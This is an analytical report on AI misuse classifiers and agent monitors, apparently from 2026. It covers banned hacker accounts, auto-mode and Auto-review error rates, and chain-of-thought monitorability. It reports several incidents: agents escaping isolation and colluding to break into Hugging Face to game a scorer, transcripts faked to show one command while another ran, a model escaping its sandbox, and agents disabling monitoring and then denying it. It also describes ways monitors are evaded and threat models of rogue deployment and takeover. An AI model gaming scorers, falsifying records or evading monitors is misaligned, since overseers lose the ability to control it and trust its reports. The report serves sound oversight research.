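AI developers publish reports on misuse they have detected, but the model has usually given some help before they detect it. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of the accounts were used to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware, and 6.5% were used to move through a network the attacker had already entered.

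The share of these attackers that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The company thinks AI is making attackers more dangerous, but the rise could also come from investigators finding more of the serious cases. The 832 include only banned accounts with enough detail to study.

The report also shows how signals of danger become less useful over time. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so counting techniques no longer separates them well. Anthropic found a better signal in the software that attackers build around the model to link the stages of an attack, and expects this signal to last longer.

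Bans can come too late to protect the victims. Anthropic banned the accounts in each case described in its report on misuse up to August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, but one break-in in the report went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.

Such reports can't give a miss rate either. A developer that bans 800 hackers has caught 80% of them if there were 1,000, but 0.8% if there were 100,000. The reports also leave out how many honest customers the developer banned by mistake.

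Anthropic says it found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models up to August 2026. We would expect this result whether the classifiers had worked or attackers had escaped notice. Fable 5 had also been available to the public for only about two months by then.

### Who pays for a miss

The victims of a cyberattack bear most of the losses, but the developer decides how strict the classifier should be. Card networks dealt with a similar problem by making shops pay for counterfeit-card fraud that a new terminal would have stopped. Making AI developers pay for attacks would be harder, because few victims can show which model an attacker used or how much it contributed.

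The June suspension was costly to a company able to act. Anthropic could not sell access to its newest model for almost three weeks, and it responded with a better classifier. But the penalty followed a researcher's report rather than a loss to anyone, and Anthropic complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the suspension as the first known American use of export controls in this way. A developer can't plan around a penalty that has happened once the way a shop can plan around forged cards, which it knows in advance it will have to pay for.

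Such a penalty could also discourage outsiders from looking for bypasses, or developers from disclosing them, if they expect a suspension to follow. Anthropic has so far done the opposite and opened a programme for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks.

### What attackers learn, and what the server controls

An attacker can't test against Fable 5's classifiers without sending requests to Anthropic. But Anthropic tells users when it has blocked a request, so the attacker learns whether each attempt was blocked. In Anthropic's automated tests, the attacking program could go back after a block and try something else, and it succeeded 5.4% of the time on mostly simple tasks.

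Anthropic could send the request to Opus 4.8 without showing the notice. Facebook did something similar when it let phishers see messages that nobody else received. But honest users would get weaker answers without knowing why, and a programmer might trust a security check that the better model never performed. The notice gives attackers less help if the developer also closes accounts after repeated suspicious requests.

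The server is a strong control point. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with AI agents, runs on the customer's computer, where the customer can try to change anything. One of CrowdStrike's groups tried to remove an instruction in the tool that limits hacking to authorised tests. But customers can't delete a classifier on Anthropic's server. The server's strength as a control point still depends on the developer sending all its traffic through the classifiers, which Anthropic failed to do for its contractors.

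### The attacks of October 2026

Misuse classifiers have not stopped people from using guarded models for serious crimes. *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, 2026) describes a hacker who set AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites from late September. The agents broke into over 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The campaign appeared to use Claude Code and DeepSeek, a Chinese family of open models. It cost roughly $5,000, or about $50 per break-in.

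Other investigators reported similar mixtures that month. A group called CyberCartel used models from Anthropic, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot AI against more than 400 Latin American financial targets, according to The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks*. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) describes thefts from four Ukrainian organisations.

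Someone using Claude Code isn't necessarily using a Claude model. The technology newsletter *Outcome Ops* (o16g, 2026) describes a way to run the tool on a DeepSeek model for as little as a seventeenth of the cost. Satter doesn't say which Claude model the hacker used, if any.

Stronger evidence comes from CrowdStrike's four groups, which attacked between May and August. They mostly used Claude, nearly always chose older models over the newest, and exploited ordinary security failings that the victims could have fixed. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) likewise reports that the hackers in the Talos logs mostly used closed models, but Talos was likely to find closed models because it collected those logs from tools such as Claude Code and Gemini.

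This evidence counts against the protection on older models more than against Fable 5's classifiers. It also suggests that guarding only the newest model does little to stop attackers who need speed and volume rather than rare skill. A safeguard that raised the cost of a break-in from $50 to $250 would still leave a profit for anyone who could sell the stolen data for $1,000.

### How much a win on guarded models buys

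Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, have no control point. Alger (2026) reports that researchers at ThreatDown found 6,644 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored". People and programs downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. Most of those downloads may have been harmless, but Talos watched one hacker switch to an uncensored model after one with safeguards refused.

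Suppose 100 criminals could each break into 50 companies with a guarded model, or 30 with an open one. If perfect classifiers drove them all to the open model, break-ins would fall by only 40%, from 5,000 to 3,000, even though the developer would see misuse of its own model drop to zero. The fall in break-ins would be smaller still as open models improved.

Strict classifiers can also drive defenders to other models. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company first asked a closed model for help, but it refused, so the company used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model (Forlini, 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*). Some people cite this case as a reason to keep open models available. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that such models could enable devastating attacks and that governments may need to restrict them.

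Because the best open models are some months behind, a win on guarded models mainly gives defenders time. In June 2026 Anthropic expected other companies to be able to release models as capable as Mythos, with fewer protections, within six to 12 months. How much harm the classifiers prevent depends on how many computers are fixed in that time. For example, vetted organisations might use a guarded model to find a set of flaws. If 80% of the affected computers have the fix before an open model can find those flaws too, the classifiers have prevented most of the harm, but if only 20% have it, they have mostly delayed the attacks.

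## How agent monitors work and what they have caught and missed

*Agent monitors* review an AI agent's actions, and sometimes its reasoning, for harm that its user never asked for. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to tidy up some old files, and the agent might delete a whole team's work. Misuse classifiers, such as Reflection AI's probe, look instead for people who want an AI model to do harm, like a criminal who tells an agent to break into a company's network.

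Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager and take a step the user wouldn't have approved, or it may misjudge what a command will affect. It may also follow instructions that somebody planted in a web page or file, or pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it wasn't seeing this last case in practice.

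Monitors don't have to overcome any evasion to catch an agent that makes an honest mistake. Overeager agents are harder to catch because their reasoning contains nothing hostile. Some of them also work around whatever blocks them, which makes them evaders, much like spammers.

### One task, from log to reviewer

An agent at Anthropic tried to upload a report to an internal drive. The upload failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.

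A full log of such a task contains the engineer's request, the agent's chain of thought (its written reasoning), each command it issued, and the output, such as the error message from the drive. A second model reads the log and judges whether the agent did something wrong. OpenAI's monitors look for deception, cheating, data leaks, sabotage, destructive behaviour and attempts to bypass safeguards.

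The reviewing model also grades how serious the problem is. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study that graded flagged sessions on two scales from 0 to 10. On the harm scale, 0 was a change on the user's own machine that they could fully reverse, 7 was deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was leaking a company's entire source code. The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which separates agents that overstepped from those that followed instructions.

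The grade determines whether a person reviews a case, and how soon. At OpenAI in March 2026, the more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

A monitor can review the log after the fact or check each action before it happens. A later review allows time to consider the whole task, but the report would already be public. Checking beforehand can prevent the leak, as it did in Anthropic's case, but it has to be quick and can't take into account what the agent will do next.

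### OpenAI's figures from March 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, the work that agents do for its staff. The monitor was another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reviewed each task afterward and could read everything the agent had seen and done, as well as its reasoning.

OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of task records over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. None triggered a top-level alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model consistently works towards a hidden goal. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported and found additional incidents.

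The monitor caught agents trying to upload files to the public internet, disguising commands, and calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions. One agent received the question "What is the time" hundreds of times, apparently from an automated program, and began answering with demands to delete the user's login keys.

Like Anthropic's counts of banned accounts, these figures can't give a miss rate, because they don't include misbehaviour that the monitor failed to flag. OpenAI's lack of top-level alerts could mean that no model schemed, or that one did and the monitor missed it.

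GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that comparing a monitor's catches with employees' reports reveals little if employees notice only obvious cases. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times obviously and 100 times subtly, and employees report 20 of the obvious cases. A monitor that catches every obvious case and no subtle ones would catch all 20 reported cases but miss half of the misbehaviour.

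To measure how often their monitors miss harmful behavior, OpenAI and Anthropic both write synthetic records of an agent doing something harmful and check whether the monitor flags them. A second filter or a human reviewer may still dismiss a flagged record. If, for example, the monitor flags 90% of the synthetic records, the second filter keeps 60% of those, and reviewers act on 80% of what reaches them, the company responds to only 43%. GovAI notes that Anthropic publishes the share its monitor flags but not the share that reaches a person, and recommends that companies report the rate at every stage, as well as the delay between an attack and its detection.

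The second filter can matter a lot. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's document, Anthropic's filters pass about 50 task records a week to human reviewers, and monitoring doesn't cover all of the company's use of agents.

A monitor also can't catch anything in records it never reads. Anthropic first reviewed 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for incidents in which a model had reached real outside systems. A later scan of about 481 million records found one more incident, as Goryachev reports in *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times* (2026).

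### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's 99.9% figure covered coding work, but its most serious known incident happened outside that work. In July 2026, the company was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a code, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

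The agents got round both restrictions. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research study what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

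The agents already knew how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They wrongly expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Impossible tasks seem to have encouraged this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in.

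The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries, all on a small scale. In every case they saw where an agent explained its motive, the stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its own scorers and monitors read. Both accounts could be true if the researchers' transcripts came from a different set of records, but neither account shows whether they did. The researchers' remit did not include checking OpenAI's report.

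The investigation had other limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of the incident. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read over 1,000 very long transcripts.

### Which alarms went off

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), neither the company's chain-of-thought monitors nor the system that reviews risky actions for its customers ran on these tests. OpenAI did have ordinary security monitoring, which watches for unusual activity on its networks and accounts.

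| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission | Leaders handling the July alerts did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the internal network | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a service that the agents had overloaded | Staff found the break-in, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
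| 11–13 July | OpenAI reports no alert during the attack on Hugging Face | None |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of internal accounts | Staff stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

The 27 June alert was correct and came two weeks before the agents first got into Hugging Face. The staff who investigated it found the message board but let the test continue, so a more accurate detector would not have helped at that point. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

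Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, and staff connected the two when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Forlini concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that the monitoring was inadequate, because the researchers running the test never learned from it what their agents were doing.

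### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or in tests. For its more powerful Astra models, it requires monitoring for all tool use.

The company also changed what happens after an alert. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. The company now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If that person can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

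An hour's delay would have been short enough to limit the damage at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one server to administrator-level access across several clusters. CrowdStrike estimates that human intruders take an average of 29 minutes to reach a second system, so an hour would be too slow against many of them. OpenAI is working on automatically shutting down tests if nobody responds.

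OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but the company had already used the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this behaviour, so the claim is weaker evidence of how they would handle behaviour that nobody has seen before. To prevent the breach, the people who got the page would also have had to stop the test.

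### Checks before each action

OpenAI also ran the action reviewer its customers use on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. Developers have published more error rates for these reviewers than for monitors that run after an agent has acted.

Claude Code originally asked users to approve commands and changes to files. Users approved 97% of the requests, which suggests that many were clicking without reading. In *auto mode*, a classifier decides instead:

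1. Actions that only read or search go ahead unchecked, as do edits inside the project's folder.
2. For most other actions, a fast check answers yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
3. If the fast check would block the action, the same model considers it again, this time reasoning before it decides.
4. The agent learns why its action was blocked and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

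The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve a command, and instructions planted in those results don't reach the classifier. The classifier can catch a harmful command even if the agent's reasoning hides its purpose. A chain-of-thought monitor can catch the agent earlier if its reasoning reveals a bad intention before its actions do.

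In OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, coding agents work inside a *sandbox*, which limits the files and networks they can reach, and a separate agent reviews any request to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The coding agent found a safer alternative for four of those seven and asked the user about the other three.

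The table compares published tests of the two systems, including an outside test of auto mode summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

| System | Test | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Real actions by agents at Anthropic | 0.4% of 10,000 | 17% of 52 |
| Auto mode | Synthetic data leaks | – | 5.7% of 1,000 |
| Auto mode | Dangerous commands planted in a coding study | – | 11% of 1,053 |
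| Auto mode | Attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | – | 7% |
| Auto mode | Deliberately ambiguous tasks (BestHub) | 19.8% of 111 | 81% of 142 |
| Auto-review | Real requests that users had approved; synthetic overreach | 0.9% | 9.7% |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real cases. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases come from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

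The outside test was built around this weakness, with permitted and forbidden targets placed side by side, so its 81% miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Some of the misses were actions that auto mode never sends to the classifier. Among the actions it does send, the miss rate was still 70%. Auto mode's performance in practice therefore depends heavily on how often real users give ambiguous instructions.

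False positives are easier to tolerate for agent monitors than in most of the older contests. If one in 10,000 checked actions is dangerous, then out of a million, auto mode would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous actions and wrongly block about 4,000 harmless ones, so only 2% of its blocks would be justified. That would be impractical if people had to investigate each block, but the agent usually tries another way.

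Human approval is a low standard for a monitor to beat. In the coding study, Anthropic paid testers to approve or reject an agent's commands, and planted one dangerous command in each session. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

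Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People who choose to approve each action may be doing riskier work, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference.

Auto-review did worse in an outside test than in OpenAI's own. OpenAI reports that Auto-review refused 99.3% of synthetic actions caused by planted instructions. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, ran 72 attacks of this kind ten times each. The attacks succeeded 19% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with no reviewer and 5.8% of the time with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. Some of the successful attacks may have done their harm through the browser without needing Auto-review's approval. OpenAI has since released a new version.

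None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of that result.

### When each step looks harmless

A monitor that checks actions one at a time can approve every step of a plan that it would have rejected as a whole. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against a scheming model, which could make its requests look innocent or cause harm inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't monitor.

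OpenAI met a milder version of this problem in 2026 with an internal model trained to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a task in which the company told the model to post its results only on Slack, its internal chat service, but the instructions for the public contest it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, where earlier models had given up, and posted the results on GitHub.

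OpenAI paused the model and built a monitor that follows the whole task as it unfolds. If the agent seems to be getting around a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and ask the user to review it. The monitor can therefore judge each action in the context of earlier ones, as a later review would, and still prevent some harm.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. One miss was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command timed out and never ran, but its severity rating might have been higher if it had been based on what the command could have done.

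In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the pause but objected that OpenAI had not explained why its earlier system detected the behaviour only afterwards, or how the new one would catch behaviour that nobody had anticipated. He also thought the company was catching attempts to break out instead of removing the model's tendency to make them.

OpenAI said on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the weeks since it restored access to the model. The same day, it found evidence that agents in a test without those monitors had broken into Hugging Face.

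## Whether agent monitors meet the conditions

The six conditions come from contests against people outside the defender's company, most of whom wanted money. An agent monitor's opponent is the AI agent itself, which the developer trained and runs on its own computers.

The break-even rule fits AI agents badly. A spammer gives up when messages cost more than they earn, but an agent spends no money of its own on its attempts, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a passing mark from an automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that some of them joined experiments that risked failing their own tasks, in order to gather information for the others. A developer can't deter such agents by making attacks unprofitable. But unlike a bank dealing with thieves, it can retrain them to pursue something else.

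### Who controls the records

A developer that runs its own agents can log every command, read their reasoning and pause them at any moment, whereas an email provider sees only the messages that spammers send. OpenAI paused its long-running model after the model got out of its sandbox. An OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz took this as a good sign for safety, because the company paused the model even though staff liked it and the pause slowed their work.

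However, agents also write the company's software, which can include its monitors, whereas spammers don't maintain the email filters they try to evade. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which coding agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra weakened its internal monitoring. *OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents had read routine coding instructions as permission. One of them then denied what it had done, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026).

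Falsified records weaken the control point in a different way, because they can hide the behavior that would lead a developer to pause an agent. In July, agents worked out how to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. With this technique, a transcript could show an agent listing the files in a folder when it was really copying them to an outside server. A monitor that read only the transcript would approve, and if the developer then trained on that transcript, it would reward the agent for stealing the files.

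Erasing old log entries is harder than faking new ones. The July agents aimed to hide that they had already seen the flags. Faking later commands couldn't do that, so they would have had to find and change the stored logs. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three investigators, has written that the team saw no agent succeed at this in the transcripts it had. Cotra also cautions that the fakes they found were fairly obvious, and that more extensive ones might have been harder to detect.

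A developer can protect itself by keeping two separate records of the same activity. If equipment outside the sandbox logs the network traffic, the copied files will appear in that log even if they are missing from the transcript. The advantage of owning the computers therefore depends on keeping at least one record that the agents can't alter.

### Whether the reasoning has to reveal the plan

Chain of thought would be a durable signal if a model couldn't carry out complicated harm without writing out a plan, much as most people can't multiply two six-digit numbers without paper. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) saw readable reasoning as a rare opportunity for safety, but warned that monitoring it misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity might not last.

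A model could deprive the monitor of this signal by planning without writing anything down or by writing something misleading. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, was reassuring about models' ability to write misleading reasoning. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, from November 2026, found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. It also found that better base models (the models before this further training) and some design changes let a model do more without written reasoning. The researchers call the two abilities imperfect proxies for how well monitoring works, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

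"Better" here means a lower *perplexity*, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and at one in five it would have a perplexity of 5. The blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity consistently accomplish more without written reasoning. If so, developers weaken the signal by building better models, even if no agent is trying to hide anything. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had warned in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that technical and commercial pressures could have this effect.

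AI systems may have begun to get harder to monitor. According to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), safety researchers argued in September that OpenAI's Astra reasons less in visible text. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in its pre-release tests of models.

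Without readable reasoning, monitors would still have the agent's actions. An agent can't delete a database without issuing a command that does so, which makes actions a more durable signal than reasoning. But actions are often ambiguous. An agent that slips a subtle flaw into a program uses the same commands as one that writes honest code. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report for AISI by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, therefore treats monitoring actions alone as a minimum, not a replacement for monitoring reasoning.

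Their report draws on interviews with 25 experts and identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. The experts disagreed about how much protection action monitoring would give if developers also blocked or undid suspicious steps. They also disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in their internal states will replace those that reason in text. If that happens, monitors will lose the written reasoning that is now their most informative signal.

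### Training against a monitor

Malware authors test new versions against a scanner until one passes. Similarly, a developer that uses its own monitor's verdicts in training can accidentally teach an agent to evade the monitor.

Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing a coding test, but nothing if a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning. Honest work passes 40% of the time, so it earns 0.4 points on average. Cheating earns 0 if the model writes down its plan and 1 if it doesn't. Training reinforces whatever earns the most, so the model drifts towards cheating without writing down the plan, though nobody intended this and the model need not have set out to deceive anyone.

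OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported this effect in practice. Penalising models' "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and made the models hide their intent. The company has since had a policy against grading chains of thought in reinforcement learning.

In 2026 OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally broken the policy while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, which it was using as its monitor in March. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* adds that OpenAI shared an early draft of these findings and revised it to address the reviewers' most important criticisms. The episode is mildly reassuring about small accidents, but it doesn't establish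 how much grading a model could undergo before its reasoning became misleading. OpenAI still expects that enough grading would do damage.

A developer can also weaken a monitor without grading the reasoning. Suppose its agents have 100 bad habits and the monitor detects 80. If the developer trains those 80 away, alerts drop to zero, but the agents keep the 20 habits the monitor can't detect. Taylor and colleagues recommend keeping the most informative and fragile signals out of training and using them only as a check. The signals held back should also be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as those used in training.

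Some kinds of training might help instead. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer, without using a monitor's verdicts. Their measure is *mutual information*, the amount by which reading the reasoning *C* reduces uncertainty *H* about the output *Y*:

*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*)

If a model's answers are equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about which is coming. The model's reasoning provides one bit of information if it always reveals the answer, and none if it looks the same either way. Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one of them through training against a monitor, and it improved monitorability in all three. In principle, a code that only the model could decode would score as well as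 plain English. The monitors in their tests got better at predicting unsafe answers, so the models evidently didn't develop such a code. However, the models were research examples and the method is new.

### Copies and shared blind spots

A spammer who loses an old domain loses years of good reputation. Stopping one agent achieves much less, because thousands of others may run on the same model. In July, some agents with the same task formed teams with what they called their exact duplicates. About ten hours after one agent set up the main message board, another with the same task arrived, took over its research and then sent hundreds of assignments.

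Running many copies of one model also helps the defender. If 500 agents misbehave and the monitor has only a 1% chance of catching each, it has a 99.3% chance of catching at least one, provided the misses are independent. One confirmed case is a warning about every copy, and retraining the model changes them all at once. An email provider that catches one spammer has no similar way to change the others. The developer still has to take the warning seriously, which OpenAI's staff did not do on 27 June.

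The misses are unlikely to be fully independent when the monitor and the agent come from the same family of models. Critics of OpenAI's March monitoring asked why a model that had begun to scheme would report a copy of itself. A member of the monitoring team replied that the company needed to watch for collusion, but that its strongest models were on balance the best monitors for now. Most of the misbehaviour OpenAI saw came from an excessive focus on completing the task, or seeming to, rather than from hidden long-term goals. OpenAI also had several monitors, including older models, read each record.

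That reply works better against collusion than against shared blind spots, which require no intent. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of harmful tasks. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one harmful task in 1,000. But if they were trained in the same way and 8% of harmful tasks fool every model trained that way, the three together still miss about 8%. Adding older models from the same company may therefore help less than adding the same number of independent monitors.

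Monitors that examine different evidence should make fewer of the same mistakes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that uses activation probes first, then a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation before people respond. The probes read internal states instead of text, so a well-worded excuse may not change their output. Taylor and colleagues consider such methods promising but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

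### Few confirmed cases

Card issuers can learn from millions of fraudulent payments a year, while AI developers have a short list of serious agent incidents. In one incident, agents in AISI's hacking tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued a *supply-chain attack*, which means tampering with software that other people install.

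Staged tests fill the gap, because testers can run them as often as they like and the labels are excellent, since the testers know what they have set up. In AISI's simulations, for example, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. But a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Taylor and colleagues report that this already threatens the validity of some audits, and the experts they interviewed disagreed about whether scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving provide meaningful evidence. Despite AISI's precautions, an agent inside one of its sandboxes worked out the institute's name and part of its research history.

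A monitor trained mostly on staged cases could therefore learn to recognise the staging, much as Kaya and colleagues' malware classifiers came to rely on clues that existed only in sandboxes.

### Who pays when an agent does harm

OpenAI's test in July led to the break-in at Hugging Face, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over it on 16 November. According to Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint alleges that the company tested its technology without the necessary "safeguards and monitoring". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and wants a court to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified,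 and pointed to the safeguards it has added since July.

The state also seeks $2,500 for each violation of its Unfair Competition Law. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state alleges OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, the penalties would total about $200,000, half of what Wijk and colleagues estimate they spent on computing credits to investigate the July attack. A court might count violations differently, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost far more.

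The suit could also affect what developers disclose. Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports on agents that disabled monitoring and on models that are becoming harder to supervise, so a company that published less would give prosecutors less evidence. Wijk and colleagues had similarly worried that their investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of incidents, so publishing less carries a legal risk too.

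Congress could make liability more predictable. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This would put the loss on the company best able to prevent it, as the card networks' rule on forged cards does. Such liability would work only if someone could establish what the agent did. Winter argues in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and falsified transcripts would make the problem worse.

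### Two readings of the evidence

Taylor, speaking personally and not for AISI, considers today's oversight "pretty decent" and says developers can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do something bad, often by reading their reasoning. OpenAI's monitoring team argued in March that to evade the monitor, a model would first have to work out how, and its readable reasoning should expose the attempt. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* also says that existing methods largely work well on current systems. But Taylor adds that overseers may be "playing on easy-mode" compared with what is coming.

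Cotra is much more worried. Six months before the July attack, in the typical known case of cheating, a single agent edited a test or opened an answer file. By July, hundreds of agents were cooperating on an attack. Cotra felt that this change covered more than half the distance to a full AI takeover, in which AIs would first take over the AI company itself.

In August 2026 Cotra expected that within six months the most advanced agents would be able to set up a *rogue deployment*, meaning copies that keep running inside a company without its knowledge. Cotra was not predicting a takeover in that time. The fear is that such agents could then disable the systems meant to find them and recruit newer models, while the company handed over more and more of its work.

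"More than half" is an impression, since nobody has a scale to measure this distance. The July agents were trying to fool a scorer rather than hide from people, and being able to set up a rogue deployment is different from trying to. Yet Cotra finds their lack of stealth concerning, because agents with the same abilities could have concealed far more if they had tried. The October incidents fit both readings. Agents did weaken the monitors, as Cotra feared they might, but they seem to have done so by misreading instructions, and OpenAI found out.

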